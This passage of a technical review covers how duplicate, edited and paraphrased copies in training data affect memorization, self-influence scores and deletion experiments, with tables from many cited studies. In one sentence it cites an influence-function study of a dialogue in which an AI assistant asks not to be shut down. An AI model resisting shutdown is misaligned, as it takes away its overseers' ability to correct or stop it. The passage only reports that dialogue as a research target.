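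Long passages have a sharper threshold. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) mixed book excerpts of 8,192 tokens into web text, with 500 excerpts at each repetition count from 1 to 128. They found no verbatim recall beyond 50 tokens below eight repetitions. Their 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 8,000 tokens exactly for 46 of the 500 excerpts at 32 repetitions, 131 at 64 and 248 at 128. Losing one copy should matter only for an excerpt right at its threshold, as in the earlier example of a model that needs six copies to learn a town's name.

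Extraction tests can also miss memorized text. Xu and colleagues found that recall dropped sharply when the prompt began a little way into the excerpt instead of at its first token. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized a passage.

The rise is not always logarithmic. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) compared left-to-right and fill-in-the-middle training for a 3-billion-parameter model, using 12 groups of 2,810 book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. They counted a 32-token passage as extractable if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1%. With ordinary left-to-right training, extraction showed the usual diminishing returns. With fill-in-the-middle training, where a passage is cut at random points and the model learns to predict the middle from the text before and after it, extraction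 started lower but rose roughly in a straight line.

The cuts fell in different places each time, so the repetitions of an excerpt were not identical training examples. Von Arx and Dieudonné think this explains the difference. When the rise is linear, deleting one of 128 copies undoes about 1/128 of the increase instead of 1/600. That is still small, but the copies are noticeably less redundant even though their underlying text is the same.

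### Both measures on the same records

Meeus and colleagues measured self-influence and extraction together. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B on questions and answers from the Natural Questions dataset. Their 1,500 records included 1,000 unique ones and 100 sets of five near-copies. Each set had one original and four versions that kept the question but replaced one token of the answer with a random token.

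The researchers trained 1,000 models and gave each record a 50% chance of being in each model's training set. A record's self-influence was its average loss under the models trained without it (OUT) minus its average loss under the models trained with it (IN). To test extraction, they trained a model on the whole dataset, prompted it with each question and scored how closely its answer matched the real one. They used BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

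| Average for | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Match with the real answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-copies had about a third of the self-influence of the unique records, but the model's answers for them matched the real ones about five times as well. These results are consistent because the BLEU score reflects training on all five versions, while self-influence measures what one version adds when some of the others are probably present.

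The model did not usually reproduce the answers exactly. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, it generated several phrases of the original answer word for word, but credited the name to a John L. L. Smith in the 1960s instead of Lee Lantz in 1977. The BLEU score was 0.499, well above average for the group, even though the model got the two main facts wrong.

A text can have high self-influence without being extractable. Training on a unique record lowered its loss considerably, but the model could hardly reproduce any of the unique records' answers. In the paper's examples, the model's answer had a BLEU score of 0.086 for a unique record and 0.062 for a question from outside the training data.

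### Why self-influence did not fall to zero

The near-copies were only partial substitutes for one another. With five versions of a record and a 50% chance of inclusion, self-influence was 0.495, or 35% of the value for unique records. If a single version had been enough and the others had added nothing, the all-or-nothing formula would have applied, and self-influence would have fallen to 1/16 of the unique-record value, or about 0.09.

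One likely reason is that the loss kept falling with each extra version, as in the ridge regression. With the penalty λ set to 2, the ridge model predicts 36%, very close to the measured value. This is weak support, since λ can take any value and there is only one number to match. The edits probably contributed too, because each edited answer contained a random token that the model could not learn from the other versions.

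Using random subsets also kept the scores higher than deleting one version from the full dataset would have. Deleting one of five versions always leaves four. In the experiment, the OUT models had trained on two of the other versions on average, and one in sixteen had trained on none. The table shows how often an OUT model would have trained on no copy under the settings of the three studies.

| | Share of the data in each subset | One other copy | Four others | Nine others |
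|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 25% | 75% | 32% | 8% |
| Meeus and colleagues | 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Feldman and Zhang | 70% | 30% | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| Literal leave-one-out | All but one example | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Copies therefore reduce scores from random subsets less than they reduce literal leave-one-out effects. In the same ridge model, deleting one of five copies from the full data has 14% of the effect of deleting a unique example, compared with 36% under random subsets. Deleting one record from the full dataset probably has a smaller effect than the published self-influence suggests.

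Subsets half the size of the dataset give the Banzhaf value. Feldman and Zhang remark that this is closely related to the Shapley value, but the relation is not close for duplicates.

### Finding copies with the influence margin

The last row of the results from Meeus and colleagues suggests a way to detect copies. They calculated how much each of the 1,500 records influenced itself and each of the others. A unique record's influence on itself was, on average, nine times that of the next most influential record. For a record with near-copies, the second-largest influence was almost as big as the largest. They call the ratio of the largest influence to the second-largest the Top-1 Influence Margin.

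They tested it on CIFAR-10, where they had not planted any copies. They trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 images and looked for the lowest margins among images with above-median self-influence. The image with the lowest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another image's influence on it was 0.6681. The two images look like near-duplicates. The same was true for the five images with the next-lowest margins.

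Six correct matches show that very low margins can indicate duplicates, but they don't show how many duplicates the method missed. It may well miss the largest clusters, because the researchers considered only images with above-median self-influence, and an image with dozens of copies would probably have too little to qualify. The forty ship pages would be excluded for this reason, though a pair of reprints might qualify. The method also requires training a thousand models, so comparing the texts directly takes much less computation whenever the copies look alike.

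### Common knowledge or hidden risk

Zhang and colleagues regard the low scores of duplicated text as an advantage. Earlier searches for memorized text mostly found strings that appear many times in the training data, and researchers had to write rules to filter them out. Self-influence filters them automatically. Many documents mention that Paris is in France, so each scores near zero for that fact. A high score indicates that the model learned a detail from one document. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the distinction in psychology between general knowledge and memories of single events.

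Meeus and colleagues consider the same low scores a defect, because someone who relies on self-influence can severely underestimate the risk that a model will reproduce its training data.

Suppose forty websites copy someone's private phone number. Each page would have a self-influence near zero, just like a page that mentions Paris, but the model might well complete the number for anyone who types the person's name. A filter for common knowledge would discard this case, even though a privacy auditor would want to find it. Meeus and colleagues therefore have the better argument on privacy. The filter still makes sense for someone who wants to trace an output to a single document, because the phone number can't be traced to one.

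The choice still matters because the definition remains in use. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), for example, restates it in full.

Differential privacy, a widely used mathematical guarantee, has a similar weakness. It limits how much the trained model can change when any one example is removed. Carlini and colleagues note that this does not effectively prevent memorization of highly duplicated data. A guarantee that allows only a small change when one page with the phone number is removed can still allow a much larger change when all forty are removed.

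Some of these cases would be easier to find if researchers reported the IN and OUT averages as well as their difference. A model can't guess a ten-digit phone number, so if the OUT models predict it, they must have learned it from another copy. This check is less useful for ordinary prose, which a model may predict well without training on any copy.

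## Edited copies, paraphrases and the effect of model size

So far, we have treated the forty ship reports as interchangeable. Real copies vary more. One newspaper changes the dateline, and another rewrites the whole article. The effect of deleting one page depends on how well the remaining pages can replace it, so it would help to measure how well an altered copy can stand in for an exact one.

### What an altered copy is worth

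Shilov and colleagues measured this by planting passages in training data. They had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each, and then proceeded in four steps:

1. Choose half of the passages at random and plant each one ten times in a collection of public-domain books, once in its original form and nine times with edits.
2. Train an existing language model on the books for one pass.
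3. Test how well the model's loss separates the original passages that the researchers planted from those they left out.
4. Repeat the experiment with one to ten exact copies per passage, and find the number of exact copies that makes the passages equally easy to detect.

The result is the exact-duplicate equivalent, which expresses each altered copy as a fraction of an exact one:

> exact-duplicate equivalent = (matching number of exact copies − 1) / 9

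In one run with ten tokens replaced in each altered copy, the passages were as easy to detect as if the books had held 6.36 exact copies. The formula subtracts 1 for the unaltered original and divides the remaining 5.36 by the nine altered copies, so each altered copy counted as about 0.60 of an exact one.

These are the average values for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Change to the 100-token passage | Worth of each altered copy |
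|---|---|
| 1 token replaced with a plausible one | 0.91 |
| 1 random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
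| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Three other models gave similar results, with values of at least 0.60 for ten plausible replacements and at least 0.13 for fifty. Across the different kinds of edit, the researchers put the value of a copy with about a tenth of its tokens changed at 0.6 to 0.8.

Preserving a passage's meaning added little to the value of an edited copy. Copies with ten tokens replaced by ones that fitted the context were worth 0.65, against 0.54 for copies with ten random replacements. Copies with fifteen random tokens were worth 0.43, more than the best paraphrases, although that many random tokens garble a passage. The paraphrases were worth more when they kept more of the original wording. GPT-4o's versions shared about 29 four-token sequences with the original on average, and Llama 3's shared about 8. The values for edited copies also barely changed when the original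 passages were close to gibberish. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the models memorize mainly from shared tokens and that shared meaning plays a limited role.

The ridge model suggests that a text can have a small leave-one-out effect even if it has no good substitute, because the effects of many weak substitutes add up. With λ = 1, deleting a unique text lowers the weight by 0.5. If the corpus also holds nine paraphrases, each worth 0.13 of an exact copy, deleting the original lowers the weight by 0.15. With nine lightly edited copies worth 0.65 each, the drop is 0.02, not far from the 0.009 for nine exact copies. These figures are only a rough translation of the experimental results, because the researchers added copies and never deleted any.

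### Near-copies of heavily repeated text

With the same measure, we can estimate how much near-copies matter in a real corpus. Shilov and colleagues chose 100 sequences that each had about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, scanned 5% of the corpus for altered versions, and scaled up the counts. On average, a sequence had about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits, each worth at least 0.6 of an exact copy. Together these are worth at least 2,400 exact copies, so deleting all 1,000 exact copies would leave most of the repetition in place. Within 50 edits, the total rose to more than 25,000 sequences, though the more distant ones were worth only 0.2 to 0.4 of an exact copy each.

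Most text doesn't have this many near-copies. The researchers deliberately picked heavily repeated sequences, such as a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow the same template. But these sequences aren't rare, since more than 700,000 of them occur at least 1,000 times in SlimPajama.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a passage as unseen only if the training data contains no near-duplicate of it. This rule is sensible for memorization tests, which need control passages that the model hasn't trained on. It is a bit crude for attribution, because it treats a copy worth 0.9 the same as a copy worth 0.6 and may ignore thousands of copies worth 0.2.

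### Translations and larger models

The models in these experiments had at most 2.7 billion parameters. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* argues that similarity in meaning matters more as models become more capable, and presents three kinds of evidence.

The most direct evidence comes from gradients. A text's gradient describes how training on that text would change each of the model's weights. If two texts' gradients point in the same direction, training on either text changes the model in much the same way. The researchers made several versions of each of 1,000 web documents: translations into Chinese, French and German, and English versions with 5% of the characters swapped, 5% of the words missing, or every other letter capitalized. For a range of models, they calculated the cosine similarity between each document's gradient and the gradients of its altered versions. A cosine similarity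 of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. They used pairs of unrelated English documents as the baseline.

In weaker models, the gradients of several kinds of altered documents were no closer to those of their originals than the gradients of unrelated English documents were to each other. The gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language or capitalization. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer to their originals than unrelated documents were to each other. This similarity grew during training, and larger models reached a given level of separation in fewer steps.

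Translations are a good test because they share few tokens with the original apart from names and numbers. But a translation can easily be closer than an unrelated document and still be far from an exact copy. The experiment therefore supports the claim that semantic duplicates become more like exact ones, but it doesn't show that they become equivalent.

The paper also derives a formula for how much redundancy this causes. Let r be the share of the gradient's variation that depends on meaning instead of surface form. For n texts that all have the same meaning, the formula reduces to:

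> effective number of independent texts = n / (1 + r(n − 1))

Ten such texts count as ten if r is 0, about five if r is 0.1, about two if r is 0.5, and one if r is 1. On this account, the same ten texts become more redundant as the model improves.

Larger corpora also seem to contain more documents that match in meaning. The researchers used an embedding model to turn all 192 million documents of a deduplicated web corpus into vectors representing their content. They drew samples of between 10,000 and 100 million documents and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million, the similarity rose along a predictable curve. Above ten million, the neighbours were much closer than the curve predicted. In a corpus of 44 million synthetic documents, the similarity departed from the curve at about a tenth of the sample size.

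Close neighbours aren't necessarily duplicates, though. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* used a language model to judge whether training texts duplicated benchmark problems with similar embeddings. It classed only 60–85% of pairs with cosine similarities above 0.8 as duplicates, and almost none of the least similar candidates. That search used a different embedding model, so the percentages may not carry over, but some of the close neighbours among the 192 million documents probably just cover the same topic.

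For the third kind of evidence, the researchers trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Limiting the pool made little difference to the smaller models' loss on new text, but it raised the larger models' loss well above that of models trained on fresh documents.

These runs are weak evidence about paraphrases because they repeated exact copies. The researchers didn't have the resources to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, and describe exact repeats as a worst-case stand-in for them. The larger models also used more training text, so they trained on each document more often. This extra repetition explains part of their higher loss, although a formula based on reuse alone underestimated the loss in the most extreme run.

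### Exact wording and learned content

The two papers' results could both be true of the same model, even though they seem to disagree about whether meaning matters. With plain gradient descent, a small training step on one text lowers the loss on another in proportion to how well their gradients align. If the gradients are equally long, their cosine similarity is this reduction as a fraction of what a step on the second text itself would achieve. A translation with a similarity of 0.2 could therefore be easy to tell apart from an unrelated page but lower the loss only a fifth as much as an exact copy would. Shilov and colleagues found about the same fraction for paraphrases.

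It is still unclear how far that fraction rises with model size. Their paraphrase results come from GPT-Neo 1.3B alone, and they acknowledge that small models and a short period of extra training may have reduced the role of meaning. When they compared model sizes using copies with replaced tokens, the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-parameter models gave similar values, and the 125-million-parameter model gave slightly higher ones. They suggest that smaller models may rely more on surface patterns, which agrees with the gradient results.

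As models grow, the meaning of training texts probably matters more to their influence, but wording still matters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) looked for the training texts that most influenced a dialogue in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts all shared short strings of tokens with the dialogue. For one with 52 billion, the top texts shared few tokens with it but were related more abstractly. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports a similar shift in much smaller models for reflexive pronouns such as "herself", but predicts less change for constructions that a model can learn as a fixed pattern, such as "there is". However, Rizwan, Haider and Subramani (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that shared words influence a model's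 internal representations at every depth, even in models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning.

A bigger difference between the two papers is what they measured. Shilov and colleagues tested how well a model predicts one exact passage, and a paraphrase teaches a model less about that passage's wording than a copy does. Wei and colleagues found some evidence of this in their planted texts. They inserted one sentence from each of several pairs with the same meaning, and models began to favour the inserted sentence with as few as four copies. This preference suggests that the two sentences were not interchangeable for predicting exact wording.

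The ranking can reverse when the target is knowledge. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, added 36 recent papers, court opinions and medical cases to the training of the Olmo 2 models. They compared repeating the original documents with mixing in nine paraphrases of each, and with using only rewrites in the form of blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers. The number of tokens about each document stayed the same. They then tested the model's probability for phrases taken word for word from the originals, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model under conditions close to its original training:

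| Added text | Log-probability of the original's phrase | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% |
| Originals, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% |
| Rewrites only | −11.99 | 42.3% |

Log-probabilities closer to zero are better. A paraphrase helped about as much as another exact copy on either test. The rewrites were worse than exact copies for predicting the phrase but better for answering questions about it, so their exact-duplicate equivalent for the questions, if calculated, would be above 1.

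Paraphrases slightly harmed the 1-billion-parameter model and the rewrites helped it little, but from 7 billion parameters upwards the rewrites had an advantage that grew with model size.

Batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, also mattered. With small batches, the larger models stopped benefiting from the repeated original after about 20 exposures and then got worse, while paraphrases kept helping until about 40. With larger batches, the difference mostly disappeared. Lee and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrases. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) used large batches. In that study, a 7-billion-parameter model learned more from exact copies at first but also forgot more quickly, and by the end of training copies and paraphrases had brought similar gains. Whether two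 texts are redundant or complementary can therefore depend on the training recipe.

### One birth date in ten wordings

Suppose ten web pages give the birth date of the captain of the Maren Holt, each in its own words. Page 3 reads, "Jonas Friis was born in Ribe on 4 March 1971." Page 7 reads, "The captain, who turned 50 on March 4, 2021, has spent most of his life at sea." A developer wants to know what the model learned from each page.

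The answer depends on the target. If the target is the model's answer to "When was Jonas Friis born?", each page might count as a full copy of the others. If the target is the model's loss on the sentence from page 3, that page counts as one copy, and each of the others as perhaps 0.13 of one, the lowest paraphrase value above. In the ridge model with λ = 1, deletions then lower the weight by these amounts:

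| Pages deleted | Answer to the question | Sentence on page 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Page 3 | 0.009 | 0.15 |
| Page 7 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| All ten | 0.909 | 0.68 |

Page 3 has almost no leave-one-out effect on the birth date because it is one of ten interchangeable sources. Deleting it has about sixteen times as much effect on its own sentence. If it is the only one of the ten that mentions Ribe, none of the others can substitute for it on a question about the captain's birthplace.

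The answer column also holds only if the model can learn the date equally well from every page. To get the year from page 7, a model has to subtract 50 from 2021. A model that never does this subtraction gains little from page 7, so for that model the page isn't a duplicate of page 3, even when the target is the birth date.

Different wordings of the same facts can also reinforce one another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model with 124 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date and five other facts. They then taught the model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. With one biography per person, the model memorized the text almost perfectly after hundreds of passes but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in different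 wordings and sentence orders, it answered 96.6% correctly.

This complicates removing all copies but one. If a developer keeps only page 3, the corpus still contains the date, but the model may no longer be able to give it when asked. The model would probably do better than the 9.7% suggests, for two reasons. Birth dates were easier than the other facts, at 33% with a single biography, because they always came straight after the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people improved the answers about people who had only one. The model might therefore learn from pages about other captains how to use the single page about Friis, even though those pages are not duplicates of it.

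Whether the ten pages count as duplicates therefore depends on the target and the model, and one page may duplicate another without the reverse being true. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* counts a training problem as a duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the training problem is enough to solve the test problem. By that standard, a full biography of Friis duplicates a page that gives only his birth date, but the page doesn't duplicate the biography.

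## Deduplication and deletion experiments

To measure what a group of copies contributes, researchers have to change the number of copies in a corpus and retrain the model. The best-known experiments test deduplication, which keeps one copy of each text. Later experiments delete every exact copy of a passage, all text from particular publishers, or every document that mentions a fact.

### Keeping one copy

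Lee and colleagues (2021) searched four standard datasets for duplicates. Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of C4 and 13.63% of RealNews, even though the makers of both corpora had already tried to remove duplicates. Most clusters of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members, and the largest had 250,933.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compares 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated strings of 50 or more tokens. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. With the original data, 1.926% of the generated tokens belonged to a 50-token string copied exactly from the training set. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this to 0.189%, and removing repeated strings instead reduced it to 0.138%.

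In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) took two of these models and generated a million texts from each. The model trained on the original data reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training set. The one trained without repeated strings reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

They also found that, across several models, a string with ten copies appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. The rise was much steeper than in most of the extraction tests, where each extra copy added less than the one before, probably because the models had no prompt. The probability of generating a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a small increase for each token multiplies into a large increase for the whole string.

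For this target, deleting one copy may have a measurable effect despite the duplicates. If the frequency grows with the cube of the number of copies, which would give the factor of 1,000, deleting one of ten copies lowers it by 27%. The ten leave-one-out effects would then add up to 2.7 times the effect of deleting the whole cluster. This is a rough extrapolation, because Kandpal and colleagues compared different strings and never varied the number of copies of any one string.

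The deduplication results show that copies matter jointly, since removing all but one greatly reduces the model's copying of training text. The results don't show what the last copy contributes, because deduplication keeps it. Deduplication should also raise the leave-one-out effect of the remaining page, because that page no longer has substitutes. In the ridge example with ten copies, the effect would rise from 0.009 to 0.5.

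One result from Lee and colleagues comes closer to a cluster deletion. When a text had copies in both the training set and the validation set, they kept the validation copy and removed the training copies. The deduplicated models, which had therefore trained on no detected copy of these validation texts, predicted them significantly worse than the original model did. All the models did about equally well on validation texts that never had a copy. The decline was therefore specific to the copied text, though the experiment can't separate the last copy's contribution from that of the others.

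When prompted with the beginning of a training text, even the models trained on deduplicated data reproduced the continuation more often if the text had duplicates in the original dataset. The researchers may have missed some copies, or the text may have been easy to guess.

### Deleting every exact copy

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested both possibilities by deleting text that a model had memorized:

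1. Train a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.
2. Take the first 50 tokens of every training document and prompt the model with the first 25. If its continuation matches the other 25 exactly, record the passage.
3. Delete the recorded passages from the training data with a filter.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining data and test the recorded passages again.

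The deletion experiment used models of four sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 1.6-billion-parameter model, the one studied most closely, completed 151,598 passages before the deletion.

The filter slides a 50-token window along the whole corpus and deletes the window if it shares a string of n tokens with any recorded passage. When n is 50, it deletes only exact copies. When n is 5, it also catches heavily edited copies, along with a lot of unrelated text that happens to contain the same common phrase. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

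| Text deleted | Share of the corpus deleted | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 31% | 1.1% |

The other sizes gave similar results, with 40–48% of passages surviving the deletion of exact copies and 1.0–1.8% surviving the strictest filter. Allowing up to five token edits in the completion raised the 40.1% figure to 54%.

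The model still completed two-fifths of the passages after every exact copy was deleted, and it would presumably have completed at least as many after the deletion of a single copy. Deleting another 1.5% of the corpus (third row) eliminated nearly all of the remaining completions, which suggests that the model had learned those passages from partial copies. A developer who treated the exact copies as the whole duplicate cluster would have badly underestimated the cluster deletion effect.

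These percentages apply to page openings that the model had memorized, many of which came from templates, such as the citation notices on a study-guide site. The percentages would probably differ for ordinary prose.

The deletion may not have caused all of the losses. Liu and colleagues chose the passages because one particular model completed them, and a second model trained on the same data would have missed some by chance. They also trained five models without the exact copies. Each completed 40–44% of the passages, but only 23% were completed by all five. The total is therefore reliable, but the result for any one passage depends heavily on the training run.

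They didn't repeat the training on the full data, so it's hard to know how many passages would have dropped out with nothing deleted. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *Rewriting History*, a study of factual knowledge. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model had learned to answer during a short stretch of training, then repeated that stretch on unchanged data. The retrained models answered only 78–90% of those questions correctly.

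### Near-copies and predictable patterns

To find out why some passages survived, Liu and colleagues picked two surviving passages at random for each of the three weaker filters and searched the training data for text within 20 token edits of them. All six passages had near-copies.

One of the six was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quoted with different capitalization and punctuation or with words left out. Another was an advertisement for custom essays, which recurred with a different essay title each time. Exact deletion removed only one version of each text.

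The sample was only six passages because the search took so much computation, and none came from the strictest filter. Allowing 20 edits in a 50-token passage is also generous. One match for a page listing "Problem 1", "Problem 2" and so on was a page listing "Article 1", "Article 2" and so on. The second page might well help a model complete the first, but it is arguably not a copy.

The paper prints 21 random examples of the passages that survived the strictest filter. Nearly all of them continue a pattern that is obvious from the prompt, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a row of dashes. A model can complete these without having seen the page or any copy of it. One exception is a list of the first US presidents with their years in office. The model could have put this together from pages that give the same names and dates in other forms, which would make those pages semantic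 duplicates.

Liu and colleagues measured the share of predictable patterns in three ways. They checked whether GPT-2 XL, which was trained on different data, could complete the surviving passages, and they repeated the check with a model trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu. They also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge which passages were patterns. All three measures rose as the filter became stricter.

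The first two measures can misclassify a popular text, such as the Sixth Amendment, as a pattern because any large web corpus is likely to contain it. Copies in the OUT group cause the same problem when researchers measure self-influence. Gemini's judgments avoid this problem, but they depend on what Gemini classifies as a pattern.

A behaviour can therefore survive a large deletion even when the researcher has found every copy. If a model has learned to count from millions of unrelated pages, deleting every copy of one numbered list won't stop it from completing that list. The pages it learned from don't form a duplicate cluster, at least not one of manageable size.

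In the other half of the paper, some models completed a new passage word for word after being fine-tuned on garbled versions that shared no n-token string with it.

The results matter for machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. Researchers usually treat a model retrained without the data as the ideal, but such a model can still produce the removed text, as Liu and colleagues point out. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also reports that a model never trained on the "forget" examples in TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, still answered a considerable portion of the questions about them, possibly because the remaining examples were so similar.

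### Deleting whole publishers

A deletion can be large and still miss most of the copies. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when websites refuse to let AI companies use their pages. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with and without the sites that had opted out, which made up 8% of the data. They then removed another 4% by excluding 1,158 news publishers.

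The average score on ten general benchmarks was 42.5 with all the data, 42.8 without the opted-out sites, and 42.6 without either those sites or the news publishers. Fan and colleagues attribute the lack of decline to republished articles and other sources that contain the same facts.

The data at least partly support this explanation. Before the deletion, 0.354% of the documents shared a long string with a New York Times article, and afterwards 0.267% still did. Removing the newspaper's website and all the other opted-out sites had left three-quarters of the matching documents in place. The researchers inspected the remaining matches and found that many were republished articles.

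Redundancy is one possible reason, but another is that several of the benchmarks test common sense or school science, which a model may not need newspapers to learn. A better test is the set of 1,000 questions that Fan and colleagues wrote about specific New York Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly, and the other two answered 27.5% and 27.3%. Fan and colleagues describe this as a loss of specific knowledge, but differences this small on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. The first model also scored so low that there was little knowledge to lose.

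### Deleting every mention of a fact

Researchers can also choose what to delete by content. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted a document as relevant to a trivia question if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. This finds paraphrases that a search for matching strings would miss.

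In "Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge", Kandpal et al. grouped questions by their number of relevant documents in C4, picked 100 from each group, and deleted all the relevant documents for these questions. They then retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy changed little on questions with few, because the original model could rarely answer those anyway. Deleting a single document about a common fact would probably have had almost no effect.

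The experiment has two weaknesses. In a sample of 300 documents identified as relevant, only 33% contained the answer to the question, and another 27% contained something useful. The rest were false matches. The deletion also removed about 30% of C4, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Limiting the analysis to questions whose documents were deleted was meant to account for this, but a general decline would affect those questions too.

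Nadkarni and colleagues kept the amount of training constant by replacing documents instead of deleting them. They took early checkpoints of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 models and identified facts that each model first learned during a particular stretch of training. They then swapped the relevant documents in that stretch for unrelated ones and reran the training five times for each condition.

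Between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. Replacing all of them lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Between 17% and 44% of the documents mentioned at least one of the two, and replacing all of those stopped the models from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

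The smaller replacement may have had a limited effect because the models had already trained on other statements of the same facts. Nadkarni and colleagues changed only one stretch of training, so any copies from earlier stretches had already affected the weights. They also mention that a model might connect a subject and an answer through several documents, even if no single document contains both.

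### Equal-sized control deletions

Larger deletions can reveal effects that smaller ones miss, but they also remove more unrelated text. If accuracy falls after a researcher deletes a third of the corpus, the model may have lost the fact, or it may just be worse overall. One way to tell is to delete the same amount of other text instead and retrain.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, deleted Persian sentences about 500 facts from the training data of a 572-million-parameter model, which was trained first on English and then on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They tested the model in Persian, with four plausible wrong answers for each fact. For the control, they deleted random sentences but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer.

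| Persian sentences deleted | Share of Persian tokens deleted | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Those with both the subject and the answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| All those with the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% |

The English model scored 26.0% before it had trained on any Persian, so Persian training added about 21 points. Deleting the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer removed about a third of that gain, and deleting every mention of the subject removed about two-thirds. Deleting nearly as much text at random had no measurable effect, so the smaller amount of training data doesn't explain the loss.

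Oji and colleagues think the first deletion was incomplete because a page can name the subject in one sentence and give the answer in the next. The ship reports could easily do this: "The Maren Holt ran aground early on Tuesday. The vessel is still stuck off Esbjerg." Neither sentence contains both names, so the filter would keep them. The model still got 30.1% of the answers right in Persian for facts it got wrong in English, which supports this explanation. After the larger deletion, that share fell to 24.4%, about the same as for the English model.

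Some of the remaining accuracy came from the English data, which the researchers had left alone, but English text was a fairly weak substitute for the deleted Persian text. After the larger deletion, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the questions in Persian when it knew the fact in English, compared with 24.4% when it didn't.

Controls can also cover a whole topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed 8.42% of pretraining documents to keep a sensitive area of biology out of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained these models on as many tokens as an unfiltered model. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on tests of that topic but equally well on unrelated tests.

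A random deletion of equal size can't show whether accuracy fell because the model lost statements of the fact or because it lost other information about the subject. Oji and colleagues removed both from the Persian data when they deleted every mention of a subject, while the random deletion kept both. They also tried replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that kept the subject's name, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, perhaps because the replacements were repetitive.

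The same problem would arise with the ship. Deleting every page that mentions the Maren Holt removes the forty reports of the accident and also any pages about the ship's captain, owner and earlier voyages. If a model trained on the remaining pages fails to name Esbjerg, the cause might be the loss of the reports or the loss of the other information about the ship. Deleting an equal number of random pages would not distinguish these explanations, but deleting only the pages about the captain, owner and voyages would help.

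## How gradient-based attribution scores behave under redundancy

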